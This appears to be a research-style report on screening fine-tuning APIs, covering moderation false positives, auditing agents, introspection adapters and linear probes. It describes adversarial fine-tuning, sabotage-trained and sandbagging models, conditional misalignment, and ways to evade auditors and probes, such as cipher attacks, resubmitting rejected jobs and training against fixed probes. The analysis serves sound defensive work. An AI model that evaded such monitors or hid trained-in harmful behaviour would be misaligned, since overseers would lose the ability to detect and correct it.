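An academic who wanted GPT-4o mini to classify political statements, some of them crude, started an earlier thread, *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, in 2024. OpenAI's support staff suggested checking the data with the public Moderation API and removing anything it flagged. Another customer in the thread had done this and deleted 17 of 900 examples, but OpenAI still rejected the remaining 883. A third customer found that OpenAI accepted some training examples that the Moderation API had flagged. The API and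 OpenAI's scan of training data evidently apply different standards, so the support staff's advice was of limited use.

The academic then tried SemEval 2018, a public collection of tweets that researchers use to test whether software can recognise a writer's position on an issue, and OpenAI rejected that too. This is better evidence than most of the complaints because other people can inspect the dataset. It shows that the scan obstructed ordinary research, though not that it misclassified the tweets, some of which contain offensive language.

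The same mismatch occurred on Microsoft's service. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) reports filtering a GPT-4o fine-tuning dataset with OpenAI's moderation API, but Microsoft's scan still found violence in it. This is less surprising because the API and the scan came from different companies.

Some complaints about false alarms turn out to be mistaken. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a 2024 thread, a customer insisted that OpenAI was wrongly rejecting photographs of industrial settings. An OpenAI representative looked up the file and listed twelve images to re-examine. The customer then realised that the pictures accidentally included people's faces, which OpenAI did not allow in training data.

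That customer had estimated a false positive rate of almost 80% before noticing that some of the photographs had faces in them, so the estimate may include many correct rejections. Another customer in the thread reported a rate of about 100 in 22,000 images, or 0.5%. Both rates are for images rather than whole jobs, and neither measures the service as a whole.

Even at the lower figure, a provider can't reject a file over a single flagged line. If a scan wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless lines, a harmless file with 900 lines will contain 4.5 flagged lines on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.995⁹⁰⁰, or about 1%. Unless the provider tolerates a few flagged lines, it will turn away nearly everyone with a long file. But it can't tolerate many, because ten harmful examples were enough for Qi and colleagues.

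OpenAI's screening seems to have become stricter after GPT-3.5. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment, it missed all 100 harmful examples, and by 2024 customers were complaining that OpenAI refused files for GPT-4o mini that it had accepted for GPT-3.5. Stricter screening is reasonable for a more capable model, which has more capabilities to misuse. The complaints show some of the drawbacks, but without a count of the harmful files stopped, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the stricter screening helped.

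### The same data, accepted and then rejected

A strict scan is easier for customers to plan around if it is consistent. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, from July 2025, a customer reported that OpenAI was blocking data it had accepted before. The customer had also started two jobs at the same time with the same examples. The files differed only in whether they labelled the standing instructions as "system" or "developer" messages, yet one job finished and the other failed. The customer suspected a bug, and there is no obvious safety reason for the difference.

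Customers made similar complaints about the test of the tuned model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, from October 2025, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. A new model failed OpenAI's safety test. The customer then retrained on an older dataset whose model had passed, using the same settings and random seed, and this time the model failed.

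Chance could produce a result like this without any change at OpenAI. For example, a model that gives harmful answers to 5% of test questions will average ten on a 200-question test, but it may give seven in one test and fourteen in another. If the test allows ten, the model will pass roughly six times in ten. A provider can make the result steadier by asking more questions or by retesting models close to the threshold, but both cost money. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of questions or the thresholds, so a customer can't tell whether a failed model was close to passing.

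This case probably also involved a fault. A reply in the thread said OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job. The same reply appeared in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where customers had a different problem because the safety test was crashing before it produced a result. The update may therefore have fixed the crashes rather than changed how strictly OpenAI judged models. When a customer asked what the fix was, the person who had posted the reply had nothing more to share. Another customer later reported that new jobs were still failing.

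The crashes returned in 2026. The customer who posted the event log had three jobs fail, two with GPT-4.1 nano and one with GPT-4o mini. Each time, training finished, but the safety test then stopped with an internal error, even after three attempts. The customer said that people with different, harmless datasets had reported the same failure in February, and that it stopped after a change on OpenAI's side.

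If a provider's test crashes, it must either release an untested model or make an honest customer wait. Holding the model back is safer, and most customers could accept the delay if the message made the cause clear. A vague message leads them to search their data for a nonexistent problem.

### Reasons and appeals

Microsoft gives more information than OpenAI about a rejected file, and the two give about the same amount about a rejected model:

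| | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| After rejecting a file | Names the harm categories; the message Ayala quoted also gave a count | Sends a general message that names no category |
| After rejecting a model | Names the failed categories | Names the failed categories and shows the results in the job's record |
| Charge for a rejected job | None | Not covered in the fine-tuning guide |
| What the customer can do | Revise the data and resubmit | Revise the data and resubmit, or write to support |

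OpenAI's error messages were deliberately vague, at least at first. In the 2024 thread about images, OpenAI's representative said this was to prevent abuse, admitted that the system sometimes blocked images wrongly, and promised clearer reasons. The message for images was the same whether the picture was forbidden or OpenAI's servers had failed to download it. In October 2025, customers whose text files had been rejected were still quoting a message that gave no category or line number.

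This vagueness has some value against attackers, who learn less from each attempt. But it also leads honest customers to act like attackers. Several people in the 2024 thread about political data reported splitting their file into pieces and submitting them one by one to find out which would pass. A provider that treats repeated attempts as a sign of bad intent would then find it harder to tell the two groups apart. Naming the category, as Microsoft does, seems a fair compromise, because the academic with the crude tweets learns what the objection is but not exactly where the limit lies.

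Neither company's fine-tuning guide describes an appeal in which a person reviews the rejected job. OpenAI's customers sometimes got such a review informally, as the customer with the industrial photographs did when somebody with access to the files happened to answer on the forum. The academic emailed OpenAI to ask for an exception for the political dataset, but after a month had no reply from either the researcher access team or the safety team. People whom Anthropic bans after an identity check can appeal formally, though the decision may be just as hard to contest.

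An appeal matters most when the training file passes the scan but the tuned model is blocked. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked*, a customer had tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 examples without trouble. The customer then tried a second method, which trains on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid, and OpenAI blocked the resulting model. The scan had flagged nothing, so the customer had no obvious line to remove, and someone would have had to read the model's outputs to learn why it was blocked.

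A human review would also let the provider measure its false positive rate, which it otherwise has no way to do. Reviewing 200 randomly chosen rejections would give a rough estimate of how many were mistakes. To turn this into a false positive rate, the provider would also need the number of harmless jobs that passed. Confidentiality would prevent such a review for some customers, but many would gladly show their data to get a model unblocked.

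### The closure of OpenAI's service

OpenAI no longer lets new or inactive customers fine-tune models, and other customers can start jobs only until 6 January 2027. They can use their tuned models only as long as OpenAI runs the base models they were made from, and it will soon shut down most of those. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on 14 January 2027. GPT-4.1 nano and its tuned versions were due to shut down on 23 October, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026).

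A customer who trains GPT-4.1 in the first days of January will therefore have the tuned model for little more than a week. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. The bicycle shop would have to give the new model written instructions describing its style and test whether the answers are good enough.

OpenAI's list of retirements gives dates for closing the service but no reason. Its general opening remark, that OpenAI retires older models as it launches safer and more capable ones, concerns the models and not the decision to stop training. A customer who quoted the closure email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, but the quoted passages contain only dates and conditions. There is also no evidence that the trouble with the safety checks played a part.

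### What Microsoft still offers

Microsoft, by contrast, has kept older OpenAI models open for training after retiring them for general use. In a February 2026 post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) invited customers to move their training data to Microsoft and promised that it would soon be the only company offering fine-tuning for those two models. Hundreds of customers were already using tuned versions of them.

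Microsoft later extended the dates. Under its schedule as of June 2026, existing customers can train these models until at least April 2027 and use the results until October:

| Model | Training for existing customers, until at least | Last day for tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
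| o4-mini | 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

New customers lose the option when Microsoft retires the base model, which its schedule set for October 2026 for all six models. If Microsoft kept to that schedule, an OpenAI customer who starts looking for another host now is too late for these models. Microsoft's overview of fine-tuning methods also lists open-weight models from Meta and Mistral, and Microsoft's own Phi family. Microsoft wrote its description of the two safety checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so that description is poor evidence of how the company screens jobs on models from other developers.

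Microsoft also offers reinforcement fine-tuning, which a scan of example answers can't cover because the customer supplies questions and a grader instead. The grader is a program or another model that scores answers. The model being trained tries out answers and learns to produce those that score well. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, customers could use this method with o4-mini as of May 2026, and some could use it with GPT-5 in a private preview.

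The customer doesn't have to write the answers for such a job, so the training file contains no conversation in which the model gives a bad one. What the model learns depends largely on the grader. If the grader is a short program or a set of written instructions, the provider can read it and could scan it as it scans examples. But Microsoft was also trying out graders that run on a remote server and return only a score. With these, the provider may not know what the customer is rewarding until it tests the finished model.

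## An AI auditor for training jobs

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) showed that a check that judges each training example on its own cannot catch every harmful dataset. A provider can respond by judging the whole job, examining the training file together with the model before and after training. A skilled person could do this, but not for every job on a busy service.

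In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an auditing agent, an AI model with tools, to investigate training jobs and give each one a risk score. The audit takes place after training, so it could serve as a post-training gate.

### How an audit works

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, given written instructions but no extra training for the task. It had to investigate one job and give it a score from 0 (no risk) to 10 (highly dangerous), backed by evidence.

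The auditor could read the dataset one example at a time, or have a cheaper model summarise the whole file in chunks of 100 examples. It could ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question and compare their answers. It could also write short programs and run a standard safety test made up of the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' study. The auditor chose which tools to use, in what order and how often.

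The auditor could also adapt the safety test to what it had found in the data, because some models are harmful only under particular conditions. One tuned model gave harmful answers to 10% of the test requests under ordinary instructions, but to 84% when the auditor used the standing instructions from the training file. The original model gave no harmful answers under the same instructions, so the harmful behavior came from the training rather than the wording of the test.

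For the bicycle shop, the auditor might read twenty of the emails, ask the original and tuned models about brake pads and then about something they should refuse, and run the safety test on both. If the tuned model refused a little less often than the original, the auditor would mention this in its report and give a low score.

### Eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones

Egler and colleagues took eight harmful datasets from earlier research, including the insecure code that produces emergent misalignment. They used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on them, and confirmed that each trained model would give harmful answers. All eight jobs had got past OpenAI's own checks, so the experiment measures how much an auditor would add to those checks. A provider using both would catch a larger share of all harmful jobs than the auditor caught in this experiment.

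The five harmless datasets were Alpaca and HelpSteer, both public collections of everyday conversations; questions about proteins and disease; texts in Kashmiri; and the version of the insecure code presented as material for a security course.

OpenAI's public moderation tool was little help in distinguishing harmful datasets from benign ones. It flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets, but it flagged almost 11% of HelpSteer. In one harmful dataset made up mostly of HelpSteer conversations, it flagged some of the harmless examples, including a passage about the fear of death, and none of the harmful ones.

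The auditor then examined each job 20 times with each set of tools, which makes 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set. The provider decides what score counts as an alert. A lower cut-off catches more harmful jobs and flags more harmless ones, so Egler and colleagues reported the detection rate at several false positive rates:

| Tools | Detection with no false positives | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
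|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Dataset only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions and adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

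In the main result, shown in the last row, the auditor caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 1%. The standard test alone, the closest match in the table to the gates that Microsoft and OpenAI use, caught 19.4%, and reading the data alone caught 23.1%. Combining the two helps because the auditor can use the data to decide what to test for, then run the test to check whether its suspicion was right.

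With the full set of tools, the auditor caught each of the eight jobs at least once. It did worst on a file of only number sequences, in which a careful human reader would also find nothing objectionable. In one report on that job, the auditor noted that the tuned model had failed the standard test slightly less often than the original (4.3% against 5.3%) and gave a score of 6.

### One false alarm in 100 audits

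The 56.2% detection rate depends on a cut-off of 9, at which the auditor flagged 90 of the 160 harmful audits and one of the 100 harmless ones. Eliminating that false alarm means raising the cut-off to 10, which leaves only ten harmful audits flagged. The detection rate in the last row therefore falls to 6.2% when the provider allows no false positives.

The bottom two rows of the table show the same fragility. Removing the auditor's ability to run programs seems to cut detection from 56.2% to 4.2%, yet the two sets of tools perform almost identically at a 5% false positive rate. The importance of running programs shouldn't change that much between cut-offs, so the gap probably arose because a few more harmless audits happened to score 9 or above in one set of runs than in the other. The detection rates at a 5% false positive rate are a more reliable guide to what each set of tools can do.

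One false alarm in 100 audits is also compatible with true rates from below 0.1% up to about 5%. Even this range is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five datasets. Auditing Alpaca twenty times shows how much the auditor's verdicts on that dataset vary, but a provider needs to know how often the auditor will wrongly flag a harmless dataset it has never seen. If one harmless dataset in ten reliably set off a false alarm, a random sample of five datasets would still include none of these 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

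The researchers deliberately included hard cases among the five, such as Kashmiri and the security course. Most real training files are probably closer to the bicycle shop's emails, so the false positive rate on ordinary jobs could be lower than 1%. Measuring it would require auditing several thousand real training files, which only a provider has.

Another drawback of a cut-off of 9 is that the provider must release models that the auditor considers dangerous. In one report on the insecure-code job, the auditor described systematic security flaws in the model's code and harmful answers to 11% of the safety test, and gave a score of 8. The auditor's instructions define scores of 7 and 8 as "high risk", but this model would still have gone to the customer.

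### Harmless data, weakened model

Some of the high scores for harmless jobs were justified. Egler and colleagues labelled a job harmless if nobody had built the dataset to do damage, but the auditor scored the resulting model. A dataset built without harmful intent can still produce a harmful model, as in the bicycle shop example.

The model tuned on Kashmiri texts, for example, still refused harmful requests in English, German and French. Asked in Kashmiri how to make a bomb, it tried to answer, but the result was mostly gibberish. The auditor gave it a 4 in one report and recommended retraining or an extra filter for that language. The model tuned on the security course wrote insecure code for users without warning them, even when they had not mentioned a course, and the auditor gave it a 6.

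In one audit of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the tuned model gave harmful answers to 7.3% of the safety test, compared with 5.3% for the original, and the auditor scored the job 2. In another, the auditor disguised a request for ways to destroy property. The original model recognised and refused it, but the tuned model supplied a list.

The protein dataset is a clearer case of error. The auditor gave it high scores because it judged the data to be teaching false medical information. The data came from a public benchmark for testing models' knowledge of proteins, so an auditor with more knowledge of biology, or a customer with a chance to explain, could have corrected the error.

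A single score therefore has to cover both whether the customer is attacking the service and whether the model is safe to release. The provider should cut off an attacker's access but repair the Kashmiri customer's model. It could ask for two scores, or have the auditor describe what went wrong and base the response on that description. *DataShield* (2026) offers one way to repair such a model. Before training, it identifies the examples in an ordinary dataset that push a model towards complying with requests, so the provider could leave them out or add refusals to balance them.

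### Ten audits and a reviewer

Audits of the same job can produce quite different scores, partly because an auditor may focus on one odd example and interpret everything else in light of it. Egler and colleagues tried to reduce this variation by running ten separate audits of each job and giving the final reports to an eleventh auditor. The eleventh auditor could also read the full record of each audit and investigate further before giving its own score, which was the only one that counted.

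The auditors in this version could only read the dataset and question the models. With no false positives, a single audit using those tools caught 5.6% of harmful jobs, and eleven audits combined caught 49.4%. At a 5% false positive rate the improvement was smaller, from 40.4% to 55.8%. So combining audits helped mainly by removing the occasional very high score for a harmless job, which had forced the cut-off up.

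This is in some ways a better result than 56.2%, because it doesn't depend on a single false alarm. But it is based on the same five harmless datasets, and even a hundred audits of harmless datasets without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3%. An eleven-audit version with the full set of tools might have done better still, but Egler and colleagues did not report one.

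### Stronger auditors and a different method

Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind today's best models, so these detection rates are probably out of date. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a newer auditor. The choice of auditor model mattered in the original experiment. With only the dataset and questions, at a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of harmful jobs and Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, correctly gave harmless jobs low scores, but it could not detect harmful models because it was bad at getting them to misbehave.

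A newer model should be better at that, but it won't necessarily raise fewer false alarms. Sonnet 4 was the most sensitive of the three to harmful jobs, but also the most likely to give harmless ones high scores. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently skilled auditor can also get a harmful answer out of a harmless model. To correct for this, the auditor would have to try equally hard to get harmful answers from the original model and score only the difference between the two.

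Stronger models can also be harder to use as auditors. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 over the more capable Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to engage with some of the material. A provider auditing with its own model could relax such safeguards for audits, much as OpenAI does for approved security firms.

The customer writes the file that the auditor reads, and could use it to try to mislead the auditor. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

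Researchers have also tried asking the tuned model itself what it has learned. Models are normally unreliable about this, so Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained them to answer. They started with one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and made several hundred tuned versions of it, each with a known habit such as playing down fire risks or always recommending the cheapest house. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of these versions, to make each one describe its own habit. In simplified notation, the training minimises

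$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y_i \mid x)\big]$$

where M is the original model, Δᵢ the changes that gave version i its habit, x a general question such as whether the model does anything unusual, and yᵢ a correct description of the habit. Only the adapter A changes during this training. Because the same adapter has to work for every version, it can't simply memorise one answer, and the hope is that it will also work for a tuned model it has never met. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

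Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on nine models that had been covertly trained, using other people's methods, to answer harmful requests. A summarising program turned each model's answers into five guesses about what the model had learned, and at least one of the five was right in 57.8% of runs. The adapter exposed seven of the nine models at least once.

This result can't be compared with the auditing agent's 56.2%, though the two are close, because the test included no harmless models and allowed five guesses, which makes success easier. Shenoy and colleagues list a high false positive rate as a limitation, since the adapter tends to report nonexistent habits when a model has none of the kind it was trained on. In a separate test, it described two models that deliberately underperformed as doing so in 33.0% of their answers, but it made the same claim about other models in 15.8%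 of theirs. With that many false positives, a provider couldn't reject customers based on the adapter's reports.

The adapter could generate hypotheses for an auditing agent to check. On 56 models with hidden habits, an agent that had the adapter among its tools identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter is expensive to build but cheap to use, which suits a provider that tunes the same few models for thousands of customers. It also works without the training file, so a hospital could have its model examined without anyone reading its records. *CANARY* (2026) looks for signs of harmful training in the model's internal activity, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

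### How many alerts are right

If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d+(1-b)\,f}$$

Providers don't publish their base rates, so any value for b is an assumption. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs, 100 of them are harmful, and the auditor performs as it did when it had all its tools. It would catch 56 of the harmful jobs and also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones (1%). Of the 1,055 alerts, 56 would be correct, or about 1 in 19.

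| Harmful jobs among 100,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 56 | 44 | 999 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 438 | 990 | 36% |

The auditor is equally good in every row. With 1,000 harmful jobs, more than 1 alert in 3 is correct, and the provider could reasonably treat an alert as a serious accusation. With ten, it would be wrong to do more than review the job again. Half the alerts are correct when about 1 job in 57 is harmful. That share of harmful jobs seems high for a service whose customers are mostly businesses, but not for one that has become known among people looking for unrestricted models.

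Uncertainty about the false positive rate matters as much. If the true rate is 5%, the auditor flags 4,995 harmless jobs in the middle row instead of 999, and only about 1 alert in 90 is correct. If it is 0.1%, the auditor flags about 100 harmless jobs, and 36% of alerts are correct. Lowering the false positive rate tenfold improves the accuracy of alerts as much as a tenfold increase in harmful jobs would.

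Auditing may also lower the base rate of malicious jobs, because attackers who expect an audit may go elsewhere. That would make the service safer, but a larger share of the auditor's alerts would be false. A provider that judged the auditor by its share of correct alerts would then conclude that the auditor was getting worse.

### A second stage of review

A provider could send the 1,055 flagged jobs to a second stage, as a bank has an analyst check each alert before filing a report. The second stage could be a new audit whose errors are independent of the first audit's, or a human reviewer who is assumed to judge 90% of harmful jobs and 90% of harmless jobs correctly. The table compares these two options, starting from 100 harmful jobs among 100,000.

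| | Harmful jobs still flagged | Harmless jobs still flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first audit | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| After a second, independent audit | 32 | 10 | 76% |
| After human review instead | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The second audit removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears 24 harmful jobs that the first audit caught. The human reviewer clears only six harmful jobs but leaves a larger number of honest customers under suspicion.

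The row for the second audit is too optimistic, because the same model won't make independent mistakes in two audits. An auditor that mistakes protein data for medical misinformation will probably do so again. A second opinion from a different model, or from a person who knows some biology, would be more useful than running the same model twice.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what human reviewers add to an automated auditor. The researchers trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor tested all five in about 2,100 conversations. One of the researchers, who does similar work on Anthropic's real releases, then had two hours to decide which were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

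The automated auditor's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of them into one report. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Five models are too few to establish a detection rate, and Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide the sabotage. Still, the experiment suggests that a reviewer should get the auditor's most alarming evidence as well as its conclusion.

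It also exposes a weakness in reviewing only what the first stage flags. The researcher looked at all five models, but if he had seen only the one that the automated summary pointed to, he would have missed the other two. In the example of 100,000 jobs, the 44 harmful ones that the auditor misses never reach the second stage. Checking unflagged jobs at random would find one harmful job in about every 2,250 checked.

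### What audits and reviewers cost

When the auditor had access to the dataset and both models, an audit took several minutes and cost about $1 on average. The researchers' average training job cost $120, so the audit added less than 1%. Auditing 100,000 jobs would cost around $100,000, compared with $12 million in training fees.

That price is for the simple audit, which caught 20.3% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. Egler and colleagues say that the audits with more tools cost more, but not how much. The eleven-audit version would cost at least $11 a job, or about 9% of the average fee, since the eleventh auditor also has to read the other ten reports. A provider could save money by running the simple audit on every job and the expensive one only on those it flags, but this system would miss every harmful job that the simple audit didn't flag. With a cut-off that flags 5% of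 harmless jobs, the simple audit flags only 40.4% of the harmful ones.

Relative to training, audits also cost more for small jobs than they do on average. Qi and colleagues' ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 to train on, so an audit would have cost five times as much as the training. The bicycle shop's job, with perhaps 50 short emails, would be similarly cheap. A provider can't exempt jobs this small, but it could charge a minimum fee of a few dollars, which a real business could easily afford.

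Human review costs more per job, but the total is modest. The expert who reviewed five models in two hours spent an average of 24 minutes on each. At $100 an hour, that is $40 a job. Reviewing all 1,055 alerts would take 422 hours and cost about $42,000, or 42 cents for each of the 100,000 jobs. This estimate assumes that ordinary reviewers work as fast as the expert, who knew that some of the five models were probably saboteurs. If they took four times as long, the average cost over all jobs would still be under $2 each.

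Money is therefore not the main obstacle to reviewing every alert. The provider could even afford to lower the cut-off and review more jobs, but it would catch few additional harmful ones. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% increases the detection rate only from 56.2% to 60.1%. In the example, the provider would do 4,000 more reviews to catch four more harmful jobs, at $40,000 per additional job caught. Strangers would also read the confidential files of almost 4,000 more honest customers, each of whom would wait longer for a model.

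Better auditors and better use of the provider's records would both help more than additional reviewers. The auditor in the experiment examined each job by itself, without information about who the customer was or what else the customer had trained. This helps an attacker who can resubmit a rejected job. If every attempt had an independent 43.8% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82% of the time. The real figure would vary by type of attack, because the auditor catches some almost always and others rarely. A provider can prevent the simplest form of resubmission attack by keeping the first verdict when the same file comes back, and by giving the auditor the customer's earlier rejections alongside the new file.

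## Monitoring tuned models while they are in use

A test before release covers only the requests its designers thought to include. Banks' checks on new customers are limited in the same way, so banks keep monitoring accounts after opening them. A provider can likewise monitor a tuned model while it stays on the provider's servers, but not after a customer downloads it. Egler and colleagues designed their auditing agent to stop harmful models before release and left monitoring during use to future work.

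### Models that pass the usual questions

Some tuned models behave well on standard test questions and badly on requests that resemble their training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it questions unrelated to cooking. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

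Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger effect. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned if the instructions resembled the coding examples. Without those instructions, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

A real software firm's archive would probably be mixed in this way too. A model trained on such data can seem repaired when it is not. Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 further examples of good behaviour. The models could then pass the standard questions, but prompts with cues from the code still produced misaligned answers.

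A provider that monitors a tuned model sees the requests that actually arrive, while an auditor can try only a few of the possible settings. An auditor that reads the training file might think to ask about fishing trips, but a shop that sells fishing tackle would get such questions every day.

### The Youstra benchmark

Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested monitoring on a harder case, in which a malicious customer hides the harmful content of the training data. They made seven harmful models from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, and confirmed that each would answer harmful requests. For comparison, they made six harmless models trained on subjects such as general conversation and proteins, and 57 more that each covered one MMLU exam subject.

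They compared four ways of judging the requests sent to these models. One was OpenAI's public moderation tool. Another was a separate model, a Claude Sonnet from October 2024, which they gave some examples and instructed to look for hidden messages. They also asked each tuned model to judge its own requests. The last was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its words.

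| Method | Harmful requests detected, average of seven models | Lowest rate for any harmful model | Correct verdicts on harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation tool | Under 0.1% | 0% | 65.9–99.8% |
| Separate model | 89.5% | 45.8% | 83.0–99.7% |
| Tuned model judging itself | 96.4% | 87.4% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Linear probe | 99.4% | 96.8% | 99.6–100% |

The moderation tool failed because the visible text was harmless. The separate model did well on five of the harmful models but badly on the other two, because it had not learned what the customer had taught them. A current model would probably do better. Asking the tuned model instead avoids this problem, but the customer could have trained it to give the wrong verdict.

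The probe detected slightly fewer harmful requests when the attack was new. It caught all of them for the four models whose hiding methods had appeared in its training, and 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% for the three models whose methods had not. A provider should expect rates closer to the latter, because attackers can choose methods that the provider has not seen.

The last column doesn't give a false positive rate, because Youstra and colleagues sent the harmless models both harmless and openly harmful requests and counted all the verdicts together. They describe the probe's false positive rate as low to moderate. They didn't test harmless requests to the harmful models, so the results don't show how often the probe would flag an innocent person using one.

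### How to train a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. A provider can train a probe to read one of these lists:

1. Collect requests that are known to be harmful or harmless.
2. Send each request to a tuned model and save the list of numbers that one of the middle layers produces at the end of the request.
3. Find a weight for each position in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.
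4. Choose how high a score must be to count as an alert.

If h is the list of numbers, w the weights and b a constant, the probe's score is

$$p(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The score lies between 0 and 1. The model has to compute h anyway to answer, so the probe adds very little computation.

Youstra and colleagues trained a single probe on eight tuned models together, four harmless and four harmful. This mix seems to have mattered a great deal, because a probe trained only on openly harmful requests was poor at detecting hidden ones, and adding one family of hiding methods to its training made it much better. A provider would therefore have to build some harmful models before it could train a good probe.

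### Why a probe can survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the numbers that the probe reads, so a probe trained before tuning might not work afterwards. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this on four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos trained a probe on each original model and applied it unchanged to two later versions: the developer's own chat model, and a version trained on 800,000 examples selected with the help of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

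In each model, Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one. The additional training had turned this direction by 17° to 35°. A probe that is off by an angle θ can still pick up a share cos θ of the difference between the two groups, which is 82% at 35°. In the models trained on DeepSeek's examples, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than this calculation suggests.

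He also measured how often a probe gave a random unsafe request a higher score than a random safe one. Across two sets of test requests, this rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points after the additional training, and in some cases it rose. The bicycle shop's 50 emails should change a model much less than 800,000 examples did.

Youstra and colleagues trained a probe, removed the information it had used, and trained another on what was left. They could repeat this about 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy. A model therefore seems to represent harmfulness in many places at once, and fine-tuning that disrupts one of them may leave the others intact for probes to read. But they warn that a single probe could miss harm that shows up only in a part of the activity it doesn't read.

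Deliberate training can defeat a fixed probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training models to lower a probe's score, and notes that if the probe is left unchanged, the score can fall while the bad behaviour continues. A customer of a hosted service can't train against the probe this directly, because the provider doesn't share the scores. The provider would still be wise to test its probe on each new tuned model, using requests whose correct verdicts it already knows.

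### Attacks and topics outside the benchmark

Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against attackers who know about it and adapt. They also acknowledge that their benchmark covers only some kinds of harm and some ways of hiding it. It leaves out the datasets that Davies and colleagues studied, which contain nothing harmful even in hidden form, so the 99.4% detection rate is no evidence that a probe can detect attacks that use such data.

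The benchmark may also understate the rate of false alarms for some customers. Its harmful requests come from the AdvBench collection, and many of its harmless ones come from Alpaca's everyday questions. The two sets differ in subject as well as intent, so a probe could score well by recognising dangerous topics.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five open-weight models on AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on a harder set of 70 pairs of requests. Each pair had one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. The probes caught 94.3% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 68.6% to 98.6% of the legitimate ones. Tsatsos found a milder version of the problem: his probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

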